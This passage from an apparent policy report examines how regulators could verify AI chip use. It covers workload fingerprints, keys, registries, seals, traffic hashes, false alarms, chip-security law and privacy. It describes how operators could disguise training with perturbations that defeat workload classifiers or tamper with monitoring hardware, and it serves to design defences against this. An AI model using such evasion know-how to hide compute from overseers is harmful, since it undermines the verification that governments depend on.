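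An attack that usually works on single readings could still almost always fail against a monitor that takes many readings. Suppose, for illustration, that a change hid each five-second window of training 81.7 per cent of the time, which is the radio attack's success rate. A verifier that raised an alarm when at least three windows in a set of five were flagged would catch about 4.6 per cent of sets. Over the 144 separate sets in an hour, the operator would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of avoiding an alarm.

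The calculation assumes that windows are hidden independently of one another, which is doubtful here. In the radio work, all the labels that stayed correct under the strongest universal perturbations belonged to one device. If a change to a training program worked in a similarly systematic way, it might hide nearly every window of that program. Training also repeats the same steps many thousands of times, so a change that hides one step will often hide the next.

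Long observation therefore protects well against an attack that works by chance, but much less well against one that works consistently. The day-long simulations of the facility meter support this, because watching for longer would have caught few of the runs that escaped detection.

### What would settle the question

The radio attack gives very little reason to expect false passes in direct device matching. It is a serious warning for learned workload classifiers, because a training run can pass if the classifier gives it any wrong label, and operators have good access to similar chips and data. The concern for the signature check and the facility meter is between these two levels. Both are harder to satisfy with an arbitrary change, but Kimpson did not test an operator that adapted to the signature check, and the facility meter has no results from a real data centre.

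Testing the attack directly on a workload classifier would be much more informative than further comparison with radio. The test should report both the share of training that passes as permitted work and the share of permitted work that raises alarms, instead of a single success rate. It should measure real current with a sensor outside the operator's control, because altering numbers on a computer would leave the same doubt as Ma and colleagues' digital test. It should also measure how much useful training remains, and follow whole runs instead of isolated windows.

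If one team failed to find an effective perturbation, the classifier might be robust, or the team might not have tried hard enough. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier looked strong after several rounds of testing, but designers who could inspect it then reduced detection to 6 per cent in the worst case. Verifiers would have more reason for confidence if several independent teams with full knowledge of the classifier had tried and failed.

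## Combining fingerprints with keys, chip registries, seals and network records

A verifier can combine fingerprints with other checks. These fail for different reasons, so an operator that defeats a fingerprint may still get caught. The table lists six of these other checks.

| Check | Fingerprint failure it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | Another chip whose fingerprint happens to match, or a good simulation of the right chip | A key that the operator has extracted |
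| Chip registry | Chips that nobody ever fingerprinted | Misuse of a registered chip |
| Sealed enclosure | A swapped chip, or interference with a probe | Disguised training, which needs only software |
| Hashed network traffic | Training that a classifier labelled as inference | Work that sends no data past the recording device |
| Re-running declared work | A false declaration that fits the power readings | Extra work that the operator did not declare |
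| Inspection | Missing chips, unregistered chips or altered wiring | Anything the operator can hide before the visit |

### Keys, registries and seals

Keys and fingerprints compensate for each other's weaknesses. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, two fingerprints might be close enough to confuse, but two long random keys will practically never be the same. The fingerprint guards against someone using a stolen key on another chip. Each check can pass or fail, so a verifier that uses both can get four results.

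| Key | Fingerprint | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Matches | The right chip replied, or the operator has defeated both checks |
| Valid | Does not match | A noisy run, a fingerprint that has drifted, or a stolen key in another device |
| Invalid | Matches | A fault in the right chip's key or software |
| Invalid | Does not match | A different chip, or a badly damaged one |

A valid key with the wrong fingerprint will probably be the most common mismatch, and it is the hardest to interpret because chip ageing and key theft can both cause it.

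When checking a chip's location, a key gives a more precise estimate of distance than a fingerprint does, because the chip can sign a short message almost at once. But if the operator may have extracted the key, the verifier also has to time the fingerprint reply, which has the much larger uncertainty described earlier.

Keys can also protect the monitoring software. With secure boot, a chip runs only low-level software that its manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that physical attacks can bypass this check on devices without suitable protection. Signed telemetry is better than unsigned, but an operator with physical access might still falsify it.

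A registry covers chips that the verifier has never seen. The manufacturer burns a permanent identifier into each chip and records it in a production log, along with the buyer. The manufacturer can make the log tamper-evident by including a hash of the previous entry in each new one. If someone deletes the entry for chip 500, the hash in the next entry will no longer match. To hide the deletion, they would have to recalculate every later entry, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice.

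The verifier can then compare totals. If the log shows that an operator bought 10,000 chips but the operator declares 9,500, the operator must account for the other 500. Such a log is practical because, as O'Gara and colleagues point out, a few companies dominate the supply chain. But the log can't reveal chips that leave the factory unrecorded, so the verifier also needs an independent count of production.

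Seals protect the equipment between visits. Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show evidence of tampering from those that permanently disable the chip when tampered with. They consider evidence sufficient for verification, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Disabling the chip becomes necessary when a developer promises not to do something in future, because an operator willing to break the promise openly would not care about a broken seal. Ansari also recommends tamper-evident hardware over an attempt at absolute protection, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

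In a data centre, the enclosure also has to let heat out and allow repairs. Legitimate repairs inside a sealed server break a seal, so someone trusted has to supervise the work and fit a new one. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

### Records of traffic and repeated computations

The traffic hashes that Cankaya and colleagues propose help against disguised training because they prevent the operator from inventing an innocent history after an alarm.

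Baker and colleagues propose network taps that intercept data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, and a recorder on the cables leaving the building would miss that traffic. A disguise might make the chips' power draw look like inference, but they would still have to exchange the data that training requires. Training on a single chip would avoid this check, but it would take far too long to produce a large model.

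To test the operator's account, an auditor can choose some recorded intervals, obtain the original data, and re-run the declared program. The result should match the recorded output. If 1 per cent of the intervals contain false declarations, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor must choose the sample after the devices have recorded the hashes, or the operator could be honest only in the intervals it expects the auditor to check.

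Honest results do not always match exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. Large models involve a huge number of such additions, so even an honest re-run can produce a different hash.

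The verifier can require the software to do every step in a fixed order, which may slow it down, or accept results that are close enough, which gives a dishonest operator some room to cheat. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control these differences for inference. They also list as unsolved the problem of detecting code and data designed to deceive a partial re-run.

Re-running 1 per cent of the work of 10,000 busy chips would take about 100 chips of the same speed. The auditor could then confirm that the declared work was genuine, but not that it was the only work. To check for undeclared work, Baker and colleagues would estimate the total work from physical sensors. That estimate would have the large uncertainty that Kimpson and colleagues found in estimates based on power alone.

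### The six layers

Baker and colleagues organise these checks into six layers, each of which, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The most detailed view of what chips do | Suppliers that the verifier may not trust |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chip |
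| Physical sensors, with re-running | Can be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Almost ready to use | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | A state may be able to act alone | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

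Workload fingerprints belong with the physical sensors. The three layers that rely on people are the most important supplement to them, because a whistleblower or an intelligence agency might reveal a secret data centre.

The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three independent layers each missed a violation 20 per cent of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if network taps and physical sensors both sent their data to the same trusted computers for analysis, a hidden flaw in those computers could disable both layers. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of six independent layers wrongly raised an alarm at 1 per cent of honest sites, nearly 6 per cent of honest sites would have at least one false alarm.

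Much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term, requiring research and development, and speculative. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring are deployable now. Counting operations inside the chip would avoid the uncertainty of power-based estimates, but it still requires research and development. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature. These include on-chip counting, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware.

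Ansari rates workload classification as deployable where operators cooperate and near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research) where they don't. The near-term rating looks optimistic, because a disguise reduced detection to 43 per cent in Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

New chip features would also take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and a further four years for deployment, about five and a half to eight years in total. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in safeguards would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Aarne helped write both estimates, so they are not fully independent. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing may become less concentrated, which would make it harder to get safeguards into every chip. Verifiers could add devices to existing chips sooner, but Petrie and Aarne warn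 that an attacker may find these easier to separate from the chip.

### What to do with 1,200 alarms

Suppose a verifier checks 100,000 chips once each and the program misidentifies 1.2 per cent of them, as Tee and Happel's did with single runs. The verifier gets 1,200 false alarms. Suppose also that an operator has swapped 50 other chips and the checks catch all of them.

If errors are independent, a second check will wrongly flag 1.2 per cent of the 1,200 chips that raised false alarms, or about 14. But if 200 of those alarms have a lasting cause, such as a fingerprint that changed when someone moved the chip to a new server, those 200 chips will fail every check. The second check will then clear all but about 12 of the other 1,000, leaving about 212 false alarms.

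| | After one check | After a repeat, with independent errors | After a repeat, with 200 lasting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest chips flagged | 1,200 | 14 | 212 |
| Swapped chips flagged | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 4% | 78% | 19% |

Further repeats would not help with the 200. There is little evidence yet on how common lasting errors are, because no one has tested the stability of Tee and Happel's fingerprints. Even for the better of two runs, their confidence interval includes error rates of up to 1.5 per cent, or 1,500 chips out of 100,000. A software update might affect a whole fleet at once, as a browser update did in the DrawnApart experiments.

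The verifier should therefore follow a repeated mismatch with a different kind of check. If the key is valid, the seal is intact and the serial number is in the expected rack, drift is the most likely explanation and the verifier can register the chip again under supervision. If the seal is broken and the maintenance log shows no repair, the verifier should visit urgently. If an alarm concerns the chip's work, the auditor can request the traffic records and re-run part of the declared program.

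Like an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, an alarm should start this kind of inquiry but not count as a violation. The operator must not be able to end the inquiry by refusing to take part. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a breach of procedure, and that states could presume a refusal hides a real violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation.

False alarms are also a reason to avoid automatic penalties. If each alarm permanently disabled the chip, one round of checks in the example would destroy 1,200 honest chips, worth $36 million at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when the monitoring system can also enforce rules.

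### What law and industry now ask for

The US Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not passed as of 4 December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed it and two related bills on 3 December, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explains that his was the last approval lawmakers needed to add the three bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century.

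The Chip Security Act's requirements have become less strict during negotiations. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an earlier version that would have required location verification within 180 days. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended this to a year. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version requires a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would count as one. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require.

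Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not have to mean random. This gap is serious because the timing affects what an inspection can detect. An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen chips normally has a 95 per cent chance of noticing that 1 per cent are missing, but that no longer holds if the operator knows the date and can bring in other chips to fill the racks.

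The March text also limits the Commerce Department to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. A device fingerprint could perhaps count as a software mechanism, but a proof of concept tested on 24 chips would hardly meet the feasibility requirement. The text Rehman quotes does not require any check on what the chips are doing.

Chipmakers are moving in the same direction. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes that will require non-US neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) to use its location software, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites after delivery. This is a change of tone from December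 2025, when Nvidia announced the software but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software estimates a chip's location from server telemetry and communication delays. Nvidia also advertises cryptographic checks of GPU integrity, so the system appears to rely on keys rather than physical fingerprints. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. It also cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify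 a country, but not to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, just across the strait.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip, so the Commerce Department has also restricted remote access. Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* that, since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Enforcing that rule depends on customer records, because two customers running the same program could produce the same workload fingerprint.

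### Privacy and sovereignty

O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use monitoring hardware to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities, and that companies may fear for their trade secrets. Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that companies, not the government, would check the chips' locations, and that chip operators already collect more revealing data, such as each GPU's power draw and temperature. This is a good defence of a location check accurate to 20 miles, but it does not justify sharing power readings with a verifier, since those can reveal when and how a company trains its models. Traffic records would be even more sensitive, because auditing them means opening the original data, which may include customers' requests.

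Baker and colleagues would monitor only operators who use thousands of AI chips for several months, so ordinary users and most researchers would not be monitored. For the remaining operators, Petrie and Aarne propose a guarantee processor, a small computer beside the AI chip that checks a rule locally without revealing the model's details to auditors. Its design would be public so that outsiders could look for backdoors, and nobody could change its rules without approval from parties named in advance. This would answer much of the privacy objection, but someone would first have to build the processor and show that it is secure.

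The sovereignty objection is that a country dependent on imported chips may not want a foreign company or government to monitor them, and it will object more strongly if the same system can switch them off. CSIS asks whether technical controls inside exported chips would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Attestation keys add to the distrust in a treaty between rivals, because a state may not trust keys issued by a manufacturer in another state. With device fingerprints, each party could register the chips with its own program and would not have to trust the manufacturer's secrets, but the parties would still have to agree on access to the chips before sale.

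One reply is that monitoring could replace broader restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks could let companies keep selling chips to countries that might otherwise face export controls, though they accept that governments might need extremely high confidence before removing existing controls. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US licensing rules risked "vilifying an entire region", but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval. A government that accepted monitoring would gain access to chips, but the country supplying them would gain a permanent view into its data centres. It would get the same view in return only under a reciprocal agreement.
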